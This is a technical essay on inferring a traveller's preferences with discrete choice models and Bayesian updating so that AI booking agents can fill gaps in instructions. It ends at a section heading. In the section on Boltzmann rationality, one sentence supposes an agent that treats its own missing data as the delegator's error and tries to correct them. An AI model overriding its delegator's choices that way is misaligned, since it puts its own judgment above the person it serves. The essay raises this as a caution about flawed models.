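# Inferring What a Person Wants from Past Choices: Discrete Choice Models as Priors for AI Agents

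## Choice models and the problem of acting for someone else

An AI agent that books a train for someone usually has to make choices that its instructions leave open. Suppose a traveller writes, "Book me a train for Thursday's meeting," and two trains arrive in time. Train A costs €40 and takes 150 minutes, while Train B costs €60 and takes 90. Nothing in the message favours either one, and the ticket may be non-refundable. A more exact instruction can still leave out something that matters. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) describes a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out.

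But the traveller has booked trains before, and those bookings are evidence of what they want. Discrete choice models are statistical models that use this kind of evidence. Econometricians developed them to explain and forecast how people choose among a few separate options, such as car, bus and train. A fitted model gives the probability that a person picks each option in a choice set (the options open to them on one occasion). An agent could fit such a model to the record of its delegator (the person it chooses for) and use it whenever instructions don't settle a choice. The record consists of the delegator's past choices and the options and circumstances of each.

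There is some direct evidence that past choices can predict what a person will choose better than written instructions can. Ellis and Huang had 267 adults in the United States choose between 13 pairs of lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose between 13 new pairs. An agent that had only a subject's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones, and an agent that had only the written instructions predicted 71%. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions. The gap is small, though, and lotteries with stated odds are simpler than travel. The agents were also language models reading a list of choices, with no fitted choice model. The result does support the modest premise that people reveal things in choosing that they fail to put into words. But Ellis and Huang scored each agent by what the subject went on to choose, and an agent might reasonably aim at something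 else.

### Four things the agent might aim at

The agent could try to book the train the delegator would have picked themselves. It could aim at present intent, what the delegator wants done on this occasion, as far as they have expressed it. It could aim at whatever would benefit the delegator most. Or it could aim at endorsement, the approval the delegator would give a choice on reflection if they were informed and free of pressure.

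On most trips, a person's habits, present intent, welfare and considered judgment favour the same option, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose the delegator nearly always takes the fast train, but this week they are paying out of their own pocket and have said that money is tight. Their present intent therefore favours the slow train. The slow train might also be better for them if it leaves later and lets them sleep. Yet if they saw what a year of fast trains had cost, they might decide that the speed was worth the money and endorse the fast train for every trip but this one.

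The distinctions follow a longer list in Gabriel (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, which separates instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, and interest or well-being as goals that an AI system could serve. Revealed preferences are those shown in a person's behaviour. Informed preferences are those the person would have if they were rational and knew the facts, which comes close to endorsement. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), AI researchers often confuse these goals. That paper classes the usual methods for inferring goals from behaviour as targeting revealed preferences, and methods that try to remove cognitive biases as targeting informed preferences.

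A discrete choice model estimates only what the delegator would choose. Bierlaire's university course, *Introduction to choice models*, presents the theory as descriptive (about how people behave), not normative (about how they should behave). Gabriel doubts that revealed preferences carry much authority over what an artificial agent ought to do, because people choose badly for many reasons. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with human values, since preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (fitted to what a person has learned to settle for).

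These objections matter less for a train ticket than for a loan or a medical decision. In routine booking, the estimate is more likely to miss the person's present intent because this Thursday differs from other Thursdays in some way that the record does not contain. The estimate is still useful, because past choices are the only one of the four targets for which data accumulate without anyone's effort, and they are evidence about the other three. Someone who has paid for speed on forty earlier trips probably wants it again, and may well be right to want it. Inferring what people would endorse from what they chose requires further evidence and assumptions.

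### Random utility and the logit formula

The standard discrete choice model supposes that each option has a utility for the person choosing, and that the person takes the option whose utility is highest. The analyst sees only part of that utility. So the model splits it in two:

U = V + ε

V, the part of utility that the analyst can compute, is the sum of the option's attributes, each multiplied by a taste coefficient. The coefficient is the amount that one unit of the attribute, such as a euro or a minute, adds to or subtracts from utility. The error term ε stands for everything else that affects the choice, such as a preferred station or a colleague on the same train.

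Let the traveller's coefficients be −0.05 per euro and −0.02 per minute. Then:

V(A) = −0.05 × 40 − 0.02 × 150 = −5.0

V(B) = −0.05 × 60 − 0.02 × 90 = −4.8

Train B has slightly higher utility. Each minute of travel lowers the traveller's utility by 0.02 and each euro spent lowers it by 0.05, so saving a minute is worth 0.02/0.05 = €0.40 and saving an hour is worth €24. Train B saves an hour for €20 more, a net gain of €4.

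If V were all that mattered, the traveller would take B every time. With the error terms included, they take B whenever V(B) + ε(B) exceeds V(A) + ε(A), or equivalently whenever ε(A) − ε(B) is smaller than 0.2. To turn this into a probability the analyst must assume a distribution for the errors. The logit model assumes that they are independent across options and that each follows the same Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities take a simple form:

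P(i) = exp V(i) / Σ exp V(j)

where the sum runs over every option j in the choice set. For the two trains this gives

P(B) = exp(−4.8) / (exp(−5.0) + exp(−4.8)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) = 0.55.

Convenience was a major reason for choosing the logit model's error distribution. Normally distributed errors are at least as natural an assumption, and they give the probit model. But when those errors are correlated across more than a few options, the probit probabilities involve multiple integrals that analysts have to approximate by simulation, while logit probabilities can be worked out on a pocket calculator.

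The probability of choosing B is only 0.55 because the error term is large relative to B's measured advantage of €4. A standard Gumbel error has a variance of π²/6, or about 1.64, by the variance formula in TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a manual for transport planners. The difference between two such independent errors therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.81, equivalent to €36 at 0.05 units of utility per euro. An agent that always booked B for this traveller would differ from the traveller's own choice on 45 trips out of 100, even if the coefficients were exactly right.

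### Why only ratios can be recovered

The coefficients −0.05 and −0.02 reflect both the traveller's tastes and the size of the errors, and no number of observed choices can separate the two.

Suppose the traveller's tastes were twice as strong, at −0.10 per euro and −0.04 per minute, and the errors were also twice as large. B's lead would double to 0.4, but the difference in errors would double too, so the traveller would still take B with probability 0.55. The same holds for every other choice set. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* expresses this with a scale parameter μ, which multiplies V in the formula and grows as the noise shrinks. The data identify only the products of μ and the coefficients. Analysts therefore set μ to 1 by convention, so the estimated coefficients reflect the size of the noise as well as the traveller's tastes. The absolute level of utility is also arbitrary.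 Adding 5 to both trains' utilities gives 0 and 0.2 and leaves the probability unchanged.

NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* slides describe willingness to pay as generally a ratio of coefficients. Dividing one coefficient by another cancels the scale of the noise, so willingness to pay is the most dependable thing to take from a logit model. An estimate that an hour is worth €24 to this traveller describes their tastes, while an estimate that losing a euro lowers their utility by 0.05 units also depends on how noisy their choices are.

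Bierlaire warns that the scale exists even though the data cannot identify it. Suppose the traveller made most of the recorded bookings on a phone while rushing between meetings, but chooses more carefully at a desk. Their tastes are the same in both places, and so is the €24. But if the errors at the desk are half as large, the right coefficients there are −0.10 and −0.04, and the probability of B rises from 0.55 to 0.60. An agent that used the old coefficients at the desk would still rank the trains correctly by price and time, but it would misjudge how sure to be, which is a serious error for a program that has to decide whether to buy or to ask.

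As μ approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely, and as μ grows without limit, the person always picks the option with the highest V.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

In a logit model, the odds between two options depend only on those two options, because the sum in the denominator cancels when one probability is divided by the other. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

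Suppose the example also includes a slow train C, at €30 and 210 minutes. Its utility is −1.5 − 4.2 = −5.7, and the probabilities become 0.37 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.18 for C. C draws passengers from A and B in proportion to their original shares, so the odds of B against A remain 1.22 to 1. If C is removed, B's probability returns to 0.45 / 0.82 = 0.55, where 0.82 is the combined probability of A and B.

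IIA is useful to an agent because it lets the coefficients carry over from one list to the next without adjustment. Timetables change, so the delegator rarely faces the same list twice. The economist Gerard Debreu pointed out a drawback in 1960. When a new option closely resembles an existing one, it should take most of its share from that option, but the logit model does not allow this. The resulting error depends on the lists the agent encounters and is greatest when they are unfamiliar.

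IIA and the exponential formula are closely connected. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) retells the classical argument. Suppose that the odds between two options depend only on the difference in their utilities. With three options, the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C must equal the odds of A against C, while the utility differences add. The function that turns differences into odds must therefore turn sums into products, and if higher utility always means better odds, only an exponential function does that. Pitis also cites John Yellott's 1977 result that if the errors are independent and identically distributed and there are at least three options, IIA holds only when the errors follow the Gumbel distribution.

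Both arguments need a third option. With only two, no other alternative can affect the choice between them, and any increasing function of the utility difference can model the choice probability. A record of only pairwise choices therefore cannot show whether IIA holds.

### From Thurstone to McFadden

The idea that choices reflect a value plus noise began in psychology. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgement" for experiments in which people compare two stimuli and do not always give the same answer. In 1959 Duncan Luce instead began with an axiom about the choice probabilities themselves. As given in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), the axiom is that the probability of choosing an item from a small set equals its probability in a larger set containing the small one, divided by the total probability of the small set's members in that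 larger set. This is how we recovered 0.55 in the three-train example, and the axiom is equivalent to IIA.

Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics, work for which he shared the 2000 Nobel prize. According to the Nobel Prize background paper, the psychologists had treated individual choice as intrinsically random, whereas McFadden assumed that each person chooses deterministically and attributed the randomness to the analyst's incomplete knowledge of the options and the people.

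The formula is the same on either reading, but it matters for an agent which one is closer to the truth. A better record or a well-chosen question will reduce noise that comes from the agent's ignorance, but neither will help much if the traveller really does waver between trains for no reason. In practice, the noise surely comes from both.

McFadden tested the method by forecasting demand for BART, the San Francisco area's rapid transit system, before it opened. According to his account in Access Magazine, the official 1973 forecast put BART's share of work trips at about 15%, while his team's models, estimated from a survey of individual travellers, put it at 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons. It overestimated how far people would walk to a station, which would raise the BART forecast, but also how many would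 take the bus, which would lower it.

There is reason for caution about using the method in a personal agent. The forecast was for a share of all commuters, and errors about individuals can offset each other in such a total. They can't when an agent books one ticket for one person. The error term also means something different. In McFadden's setting it covers differences between people drawn from a population, while for a single delegator it has to cover whatever varies in their circumstances from one trip to the next.

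### The same model in machine learning

Researchers who train language models use a special case of the logit model. In the usual procedure, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, a neural network that gives each response a numerical score, so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. To connect scores with preferences they assume the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

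P(first preferred to second) = exp r(1) / (exp r(1) + exp r(2))

Here r(1) and r(2) are the two scores. This is the logit formula with two options, so scores of −4.8 and −5.0 give 0.55. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives it as an econometrician would, from a reward plus a Gumbel error. Koyejo's Stanford lecture slides, *Human Preference Models*, explain that "utility" in choice models is "reward" in reinforcement learning. But a neural network replaces the sum of coefficients times attributes, and developers commonly pool the judgements of many people, whereas a personal agent would study one person.

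Developers who use the logit model to infer rewards also take on its limits. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider preference noise that varies from prompt to prompt. They encounter the scale problem again, because multiplying the rewards and the noise for a prompt by the same factor leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, questions the logistic curve itself, since a wrong curve can bias the inferred rewards and so misalign the model trained with them. Kallus adapts econometric methods that don't assume a particular shape for the curve. The concern is fair, because IIA gives no reason to prefer the exponential form in paired comparisons.

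In robotics and AI safety, the same assumption is called Boltzmann rationality. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, define a Boltzmann-rational person as one who picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is very large the person almost always picks the best option. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this is the multinomial logit model for discrete sets of options, and the Bradley-Terry model for pairs. β is the econometricians' scale parameter, and here too choices identify only the product of β and the size of the rewards. As Pitis observes, any claim about the right β is therefore vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale.

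Calling β a measure of rationality can mislead. A low β means that the rewards in the model predict the person's choices poorly. The person may be careless, or the model may lack an attribute they care about. A traveller who seems to pick at random between A and B may be consistently choosing whichever train has a quiet carriage. An agent built to treat low β as human error would mistake its own missing data for a flaw in its delegator, and might try to correct it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) make a related case for richer models in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that a model of human choice should represent the reasons for which people act. The logit model has a coefficient for minutes but doesn't represent the traveller's wish to be home before a child's bedtime.

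### What it means to use the model as a prior

Despite these limits, a choice model can give an agent reasonable expectations about what the delegator wants, though the agent shouldn't treat them as commands. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a belief held before some piece of evidence arrives, and a posterior is the belief after it. An agent that uses a fitted choice model as a prior takes its starting belief about the delegator's tastes from the model and lets later evidence overturn that belief.

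An agent revises its prior over a person's tastes using Bayes' rule, which Jeon and colleagues apply to many kinds of human choices. The new weight on each hypothesis about those tastes is proportional to its old weight times the probability of the person's next choice under that hypothesis.

Suppose that, given the record, the agent puts a weight of 0.80 on the coefficients above, under which an hour is worth €24. It puts the other 0.20 on a thriftier traveller with the same price coefficient but only −0.01 per minute, for whom an hour is worth €12. Train A has a probability of 0.45 under the first hypothesis. Under the second, the utilities are −3.5 for A and −3.9 for B, which gives A a probability of 0.60. The traveller now books A. The weight on €24 falls only from 0.80 to 0.75, because a choice that is fairly likely under both hypotheses is weak evidence for either. If the traveller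 books A on five such trips in a row, the weight falls to 0.49, and the €12 hypothesis becomes the more probable one.

The prior has to spread weight across a range of possible values. An agent that stores only the best estimates, −0.05 and −0.02, gives every other value a weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. When the delegator's record is short, the starting weights usually come from a model of how tastes differ between people. However long the agent keeps updating on choices, doing so can only bring it closer to what choices measure. From five bookings of train A, it learns what the traveller tends to book, but not whether those bookings were good.

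Finally, the agent needs to distinguish the traveller's lasting tastes from what they want on Thursday. If the traveller writes "cheapest one this time, please", the agent should book train A, no matter how often they have chosen fast trains before. But it should hardly change its estimate of what an hour is worth to them, because a request marked as an exception is weak evidence about their usual preferences.

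## Building the record: past choices, the options behind them, and written instructions

A receipt shows that the traveller took train A for €40, but not what else they could have taken. To infer their tastes from the booking, the agent also needs to know that train B was on the same page for €60. A usable entry therefore lists every option the traveller considered, with its fare and travel time as shown on the screen, and marks the one they chose. It also gives the date, the purpose of the trip, who paid and who made the choice. One entry might read: "5 March, client meeting, employer paying, traveller booking by phone; A at €40 and 150 minutes, B at €60 and 90 minutes; chose B."

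### What each gap does to the estimate

Suppose train B sells out early on many Thursdays, but the record still lists it as available. Each forced booking of A then looks like a decision to spend an extra hour on the train to save €20. If B sells out on half of all trips and the traveller takes it on 55% of the others, B gets 27% of the bookings. A logit model reproduces that share only if B's utility is about 1.0 below A's. The extra €20 already lowers B's utility by 1.0, so the traveller seems to place no value on the hour saved.

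The table below shows the size of this error and of a second one, not recording that an employer paid. It assumes many trips with only A and B on the list, a traveller who ignores the fare when the employer pays, and an agent that already knows the price coefficient is −0.05.

| Fault in the record | B's share of bookings | What an hour seems to be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | €24 |
| B sold out on one trip in five, listed as available | 44% | €15 |
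| B sold out on every second trip, listed as available | 27% | less than €1 |
| Employer paid for every second trip, not noted | 66% | €33 |
| Employer paid for every trip, not noted | 77% | €44 |

More data won't help, because the same fault runs through every new entry.

If A was the only train left, the agent should learn nothing from the booking. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues, 2021) states that a choice from a single option "reveals nothing about her preferences". If the slow train C, at €30 and 210 minutes, was also available, the traveller paid €10 more to save an hour, which is evidence that they value time. An agent that puts a weight of 0.80 on a value of time of €24 an hour and 0.20 on €12 should then raise the first weight to 0.84. If it wrongly believes that B was available too, it lowers that weight to 0.79 instead.

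Retailers have a harder version of this problem. A vending machine owner who counts stock only when refilling the machine doesn't know when each product ran out, or which customers settled for a substitute. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (Wang, Jiang and Chen, 2026) gives an example with three products and eight customers in which 1,680 different sequences of purchases fit the same stock counts. It shows that under a logit model the probability of the counts reduces to a single integral, however many products sell out. For *Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) tracked 54 vending machines every four hours and found that correcting for availability changed the demand estimates significantly. A personal agent can avoid this problem by saving the list of trains at the moment of booking. If it has only receipts for older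 trips, it should treat B's availability as unknown.

The agent should also save the fares displayed when the traveller chooses, rather than look them up afterwards. If the site adds a fee later, the agent should still keep the displayed fare. Fares that don't match what the traveller saw make the traveller seem less sensitive to price than they are. If the estimated price coefficient shrinks from −0.05 to −0.04 as a result, an hour appears to be worth €30 instead of €24.

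Who pays for a flight can affect the choice of airline as well as the fare. *Reaching for Gold* (Orhun, Guo and Hagemann, 2022) studied members of a leading US airline's frequent-flyer programme. As members came closer to earning points at the pace needed for elite status, they became more likely to choose the airline even when competitors had more appealing flights, and to pay higher prices. *Study Finds that Frequent-Flyer Programs Increase Cost of Business Travel*, a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, says the employer loses out when it bears the cost. An agent that didn't know about the points would attribute those bookings to a preference for the airline.

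The remaining fields, which give each trip's purpose, its date and who booked it, prevent simpler mistakes. An hour may be worth more before a client meeting than on holiday, and without the purpose of each trip, the agent will estimate an average that suits neither. Dates let the agent give old bookings less weight if tastes have changed. A train booked by a secretary reflects the secretary's guess about what the traveller wants. When the agent made the booking itself, counting it as evidence would only reinforce the agent's own guess.

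Searches that ended without a booking belong in the record too, because without them the agent would never learn at what fare the traveller decides to stay at home. Under IIA, leaving them out does not distort the estimated trade-off between trains.

### Options offered and options noticed

Even a perfect copy of the search page can mislead, because people don't read everything on it. The traveller may have stopped at the third result, or filtered out trains with a change. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys the more expensive of two packs of peanuts because they notice only its flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

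Unnoticed options can substantially change the results of real studies. Barseghyan and colleagues examined households' choices of deductible for car collision insurance, the part of a claim that the household pays. They found that more than three in four households made choices that made sense only if they had picked from fewer deductibles than the insurer offered. Once the analysis allowed for this, modest risk aversion could explain the data, whereas some earlier studies had reported implausibly high levels. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) finds a similar effect for breakfast cereal. It estimates the share each brand would have if every shopper considered all five brands. In one market, allowing for unobserved choice sets raises Kellogg's estimated share from 28% to 35% and moves it from second place to first.

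Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, describe two remedies. One is to average the choice probabilities over the sets of options the person might have considered. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the traveller noticed B. Under the €24 hypothesis, a traveller who noticed B chooses A with probability 0.45, and one who didn't is certain to choose A because it was the only option. The overall probability of A is 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.62. Under the €12 hypothesis it is 0.72. If the traveller books A, the agent lowers its weight on €24 from 0.80 to 0.77. It would lower the weight to 0.75 if it were certain that the traveller had seen B. This method requires a model of what people notice, and the number of possible sets grows quickly. With ten trains on the page, 512 different sets contain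 the one the traveller booked.

The other remedy is to compare the chosen train only with trains the traveller certainly considered, which works in a logit model because of IIA. Past bookings can help to show which trains the traveller knows about. But if the agent compared each booking with every train the traveller had booked before, a new train would enter the comparison only on the day the traveller first chose it, and it would look far more attractive than it is. Guevara, in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, found that the survey had been imprecise about when the method gives reliable estimates. The survey's 2022 correction requires the comparison set to treat all its members symmetrically, which in practice means the agent should end up with the same set whichever of its members the traveller chose.

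Based on simulations, Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large set when assuming which options a person considered, which seems to conflict with this. In the simulations, a person on a grid with patches of lava demonstrates the best route among those they have considered. A robot infers from this how much the person dislikes lava and long routes, but it is wrong about which routes the person considered. In the typical run, the mistake made no difference to how well the robot later performed. The worst results came when the robot's set included a better route that the person had not considered and left out some routes that the person had. The average loss was then 2.06, on a scale where reaching the goal earned 2, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set had the same extra route but left out none of the person's. In the extreme case, the person's route was the worst in the robot's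 set, and the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava.

Crawford and colleagues warn against this, because wrongly adding options to a logit model makes its estimates inconsistent, meaning that they stay wrong however much data arrives. Their advice differs from Freedman and colleagues' partly because the settings differ. Freedman and colleagues' simulations measured what a robot believed after one demonstration, with choice sets drawn mostly at random, which they call unrealistic. A traveller's record contains many repeated choices, so Crawford and colleagues' advice fits it better, provided that IIA is a fair approximation. The agent should leave out trains the traveller may not have seen, as long as it does so by a symmetric rule. When a single booking looks bizarre, such as a slow and expensive train chosen over a fast and cheap one, it is better to follow Freedman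 and colleagues' other suggestion and ask the traveller what they were choosing from.

### What people write compared with what they choose

A written instruction needs no choice set. "Never more than one change" is clear without a list of the trains the traveller turned down. Yet in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, past choices were a slightly better guide than written instructions (74% versus 71%).

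An agent with no information about the subject was still right 65% of the time, because people often choose alike. The choices added only nine percentage points to that baseline, and the prompts six. Ellis and Huang also fitted a conventional model to each subject's 13 choices. It assumed expected utility, in which a person weighs the value of each prize by its probability, with logit errors and one parameter for risk aversion. The model predicted 75% of the new choices, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for Claude Opus 4.5, the language model behind the agents. A choice model can evidently predict well from a short record when it has the right attributes.

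Whether two choices can match a prompt depends on which lottery pairs they come from. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better than the other, and two choices from these brought the match rate only to 68%, below that of the prompts. Two choices from the harder pairs, or from pairs designed to detect departures from expected utility, were enough to match the prompts. The same should hold for trains. An agent can infer almost nothing about how much a traveler values an hour from forty bookings of a train that was both faster and cheaper than the alternatives, but it could infer a lot from a few close decisions.

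The prompts fell short because of how people wrote them. Ellis and Huang had Claude write a prompt for each subject from the subject's 13 choices. An agent using those prompts predicted 73% of the new choices, about as well as an agent using the choices themselves. Claude's prompts averaged 1,546 characters, while the subjects' own averaged 239. Prompts that GPT-5.4 wrote for the same purpose did no better than the subjects' own, so the quality of the summary matters too.

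Choices gave the more accurate agent for 46% of subjects, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. The advantage of choices was greatest among people who often reversed their preferences in ways that expected utility theory rules out. One such reversal is preferring a sure prize to a gamble, but switching to the gamble when the chances of winning both fall by the same factor. Each additional reversal was associated with a 4.1-point drop in the prompt-based agent's accuracy and a 2.6-point drop in the choice-based agent's. Perhaps these people's preferences are harder to put into words.

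Subjects were poor judges of which source served them better. Ellis and Huang asked them to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Among subjects for whom one agent was more accurate, 56% picked that agent, not significantly more than chance. Most chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. A delegator who insists that the agent follow their written profile and ignore their past choices may be making the same mistake.

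### When choices and instructions disagree

For Claude, the choices and the prompt led to different predictions on 25% of questions, and an agent given both followed the prompt in 67% of these cases. For GPT-5.4, the predictions differed on 28% of questions, and the agent followed the prompt in 49% of them. Ellis and Huang suggest that Anthropic's training gives more priority to a user's stated goals, but they did not test this explanation.

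Claude's leaning was probably a mistake if the aim was to predict. Each question had two options, so whenever the agents disagreed, exactly one was right. They disagreed on 25% of the questions, and the choice-based agent's overall lead of 3.4 points must have come from these, which means it was right on about 57% of them. That is a slight edge, and an agent may have reasons other than prediction to obey a current instruction. But the prompts in this experiment described general tastes, so accuracy is a fairer test of them than it would be of a request about one particular ticket.

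### Why some instructions work better than others

People's instructions differ partly because some people are better at writing them. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write instructions for AI agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller's trade-in value was $4,000 below the price the buyer would pay a dealer, and everyone's goal was to get as much of that difference as possible. Results varied widely, even though participants could rehearse the negotiation before submitting their instructions. According to Imas's slides, personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while numerical representations of the prompts' text explained 63%. Imas, Lee and Misra call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". A negotiating strategy is different from a description of one's tastes, but the result suggests that not every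 difference between two people's instructions reflects a difference in what they want.

Concrete instructions can also be more informative than abstract ones. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who stated how important seven qualities of AI responses were to them, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated responses from 21 models. People who prioritised a quality favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but their priorities did not predict how they responded to measurable text features meant to capture that quality. When someone had requested brevity, including in a previous conversation, longer responses raised their ratings less. By analogy, a booking agent would learn little about which train to choose from "I value comfort", but could match "I'd rather not change trains" directly to an attribute in the timetable.

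People can also report their tastes well when someone asks in the right way. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then rate how much each attribute had influenced them. The average correlation between these ratings and the weights estimated from each participant's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people don't know why they choose as they do. Ellis and Huang's subjects had no form to fill in and had to work out what an agent would need to know. They would probably have written better instructions if they had been given a form with a line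 for each attribute.

Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of participants seemed to weigh all the attributes and add them together, as the standard logit model assumes. The rest took shortcuts, such as looking at a single attribute. A traveller who always sorts by departure time and takes the first acceptable train may be able to describe that rule accurately in a sentence, while a model with coefficients for price and minutes would only approximate it.

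### From the laboratory to a real history

Ellis and Huang's subjects chose between small lotteries, and most of the test questions were slight variations on questions they had already answered. The record of their choices was also nearly ideal, because they always chose alone, under known incentives, between two options with all their attributes on the screen. Success required only predicting the next choice.

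Some evidence supports using choices outside that setting. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) describes giving a language model a customer's first few choices in a series and having it predict the rest. The customer's own choices were a better guide than the preferences of the customer's subgroup. Because a long list of choices may impair the model's reasoning, the paper also reports trying a short summary of the customer's behaviour instead.

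Longer and messier histories have helped less. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether language models can pick the item a particular user wants, added six of the user's earlier records from the same product category. When the request stated only a general intent, this raised the share of correct first picks from 21.2% to 21.6% for Qwen3 and from 23.8% to 24.7% for GPT-5.2. Extracting the user's preferences from the history in a separate step helped little more. The histories contained useful information, since a user's own history helped more than a shuffled one, and a recommendation model trained to use such histories gained substantially from them. But the language models made little use of that information when given the histories as text.

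## Fitting a prior for one person

An agent with a clean record of forty bookings still knows little about its delegator. Suppose each booking was a choice between train A (€40, 150 minutes) and train B (€60, 90 minutes), and the agent already knows that the traveller's price coefficient is −0.05. If the traveller values an hour at €24, a logit model fitted to the forty choices will estimate that value with a standard error of about €6, so anything from €12 to €36 is plausible. After ten bookings, the standard error is €13 and the plausible range runs from about zero to €49. If the agent didn't know the price coefficient, it could not estimate the price and time coefficients separately from forty copies of the same choice.

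The method can fail when the record is very short. This traveller has about a one-in-four chance of making the same choice on all of their first three trips. After three bookings of B, the best-fitting value of an hour is infinite, because every increase makes those bookings more probable. According to a guide on R-universe, a repository of packages for the statistics language R, separate estimates for each person are consistent only when there are many choices per person, which analysts seldom have.

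### Borrowing from other people's choices

Few travellers value an hour of their time at €200 or at nothing, so an agent can treat those values as unlikely before it has seen any of a person's bookings. Economists who forecast totals had little use for estimates of one person's tastes. NYU Stern's slides quote Greg Allenby and Peter Rossi's complaint that economists treat differences between people as a "statistical nuisance parameter problem". Marketing researchers wanted such estimates to target offers, and they developed most of the methods that a personal agent needs.

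The mixed logit model gives each person n their own taste coefficients, βₙ, and treats these as draws from a population distribution. Analysts often assume that it is normal:

βₙ ~ N(μ, Σ)

Here μ holds the average coefficients. Σ, the covariance matrix, describes how widely each coefficient varies between people and which coefficients vary together. Given βₙ, the person chooses by the ordinary logit formula. For a stranger, the probability of an option is the average of its logit probabilities over the population density f(β):

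P(i) = ∫ P(i | β) f(β) dβ

In a simple population, half the travellers are hurried and half are thrifty. Hurried travellers have the coefficients used so far and pick B over A with probability 0.55. Thrifty travellers have a time coefficient of only −0.01, so they value an hour at €12 and pick B with probability 0.40. A stranger from this population picks B with probability 0.48. These average probabilities violate IIA, even though each traveller's own probabilities satisfy it. Adding the slow train C (€30, 210 minutes) raises the odds of B against A from 0.91 to 0.94, because C draws more thrifty travellers than hurried ones, and most of those thrifty travellers would otherwise have picked A.

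One way to estimate μ and Σ in a mixed logit model is to find the values that make many people's recorded choices most probable, using simulation to approximate the integral. Another is hierarchical Bayes, which also puts priors on μ and Σ, adding a third level to the model. *Computing Nash equilibria for product design based on hierarchical Bayesian mixed logit* (2025) uses a common version, with a normal prior on μ and an inverse Wishart prior (a standard distribution over covariance matrices) on Σ. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a simulation method, then draws plausible values of μ, Σ and every person's coefficients together.

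### Updating on the traveller's own bookings

Once the population distribution is in place, it serves as the prior for a new delegator, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

h(β | choices) ∝ P(choices | β) × f(β)

The left side is the posterior density of this person's coefficients. *Week 12*, Woerman's slides for an econometrics course, gives a procedure that an agent could run as is. The agent draws many sets of coefficients from the population distribution. It weights each set by the product of the logit probabilities that set implies for all the person's past choices. The weighted average of the sets estimates the person's tastes, and the weighted average of the sets' predictions gives the probabilities for the next choice.

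With only two types of traveller, the update is simple enough to do by hand. The agent starts with even odds between "hurried" and "thrifty". Each booking of B multiplies the odds of "hurried" by 0.550/0.401, or about 1.37. One booking raises the probability that the traveller is hurried from 0.50 to 0.58, a second to 0.65 and a third to 0.72. After all three, the estimated value of an hour has risen from €18 to €20.60, and the predicted probability of B on the next trip has risen only from 0.48 to 0.51.

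Ten Bs in a row would raise the probability of "hurried" above 0.95. But a hurried traveller picks A on 45% of these trips, and at that rate it takes about 66 bookings to reach 0.95. Trips on which the two types' choices differ more provide more evidence. If the fast train saved two hours for €36, hurried travellers would take it with probability 0.65 and thrifty ones with probability 0.35, and three fast-train bookings would raise the probability of "hurried" to 0.86.

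An agent can learn a lot from even one choice if people differ greatly. Woerman fits a mixed logit to the heating and cooling systems of 250 Californian households, with one choice per household. The coefficient on having air conditioning averages 10.9 in the population. After updating on each household's choice, the estimate is about 12 for households that have it and about 4.3 for those that don't, though the spread between households is very uncertain. But an agent can learn only about the preferences that vary between people in its population model. In Woerman's model, the estimated weights on installation and running costs barely vary, so every household gets the same two cost coefficients whatever it chose.

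Even a long record of choices doesn't guarantee precise estimates. Woerman cites a simulation by Kenneth Train, who wrote a standard textbook on these models, in which the estimates still differed substantially from the true coefficients after 50 choices.

### Shrinkage and the unusual traveller

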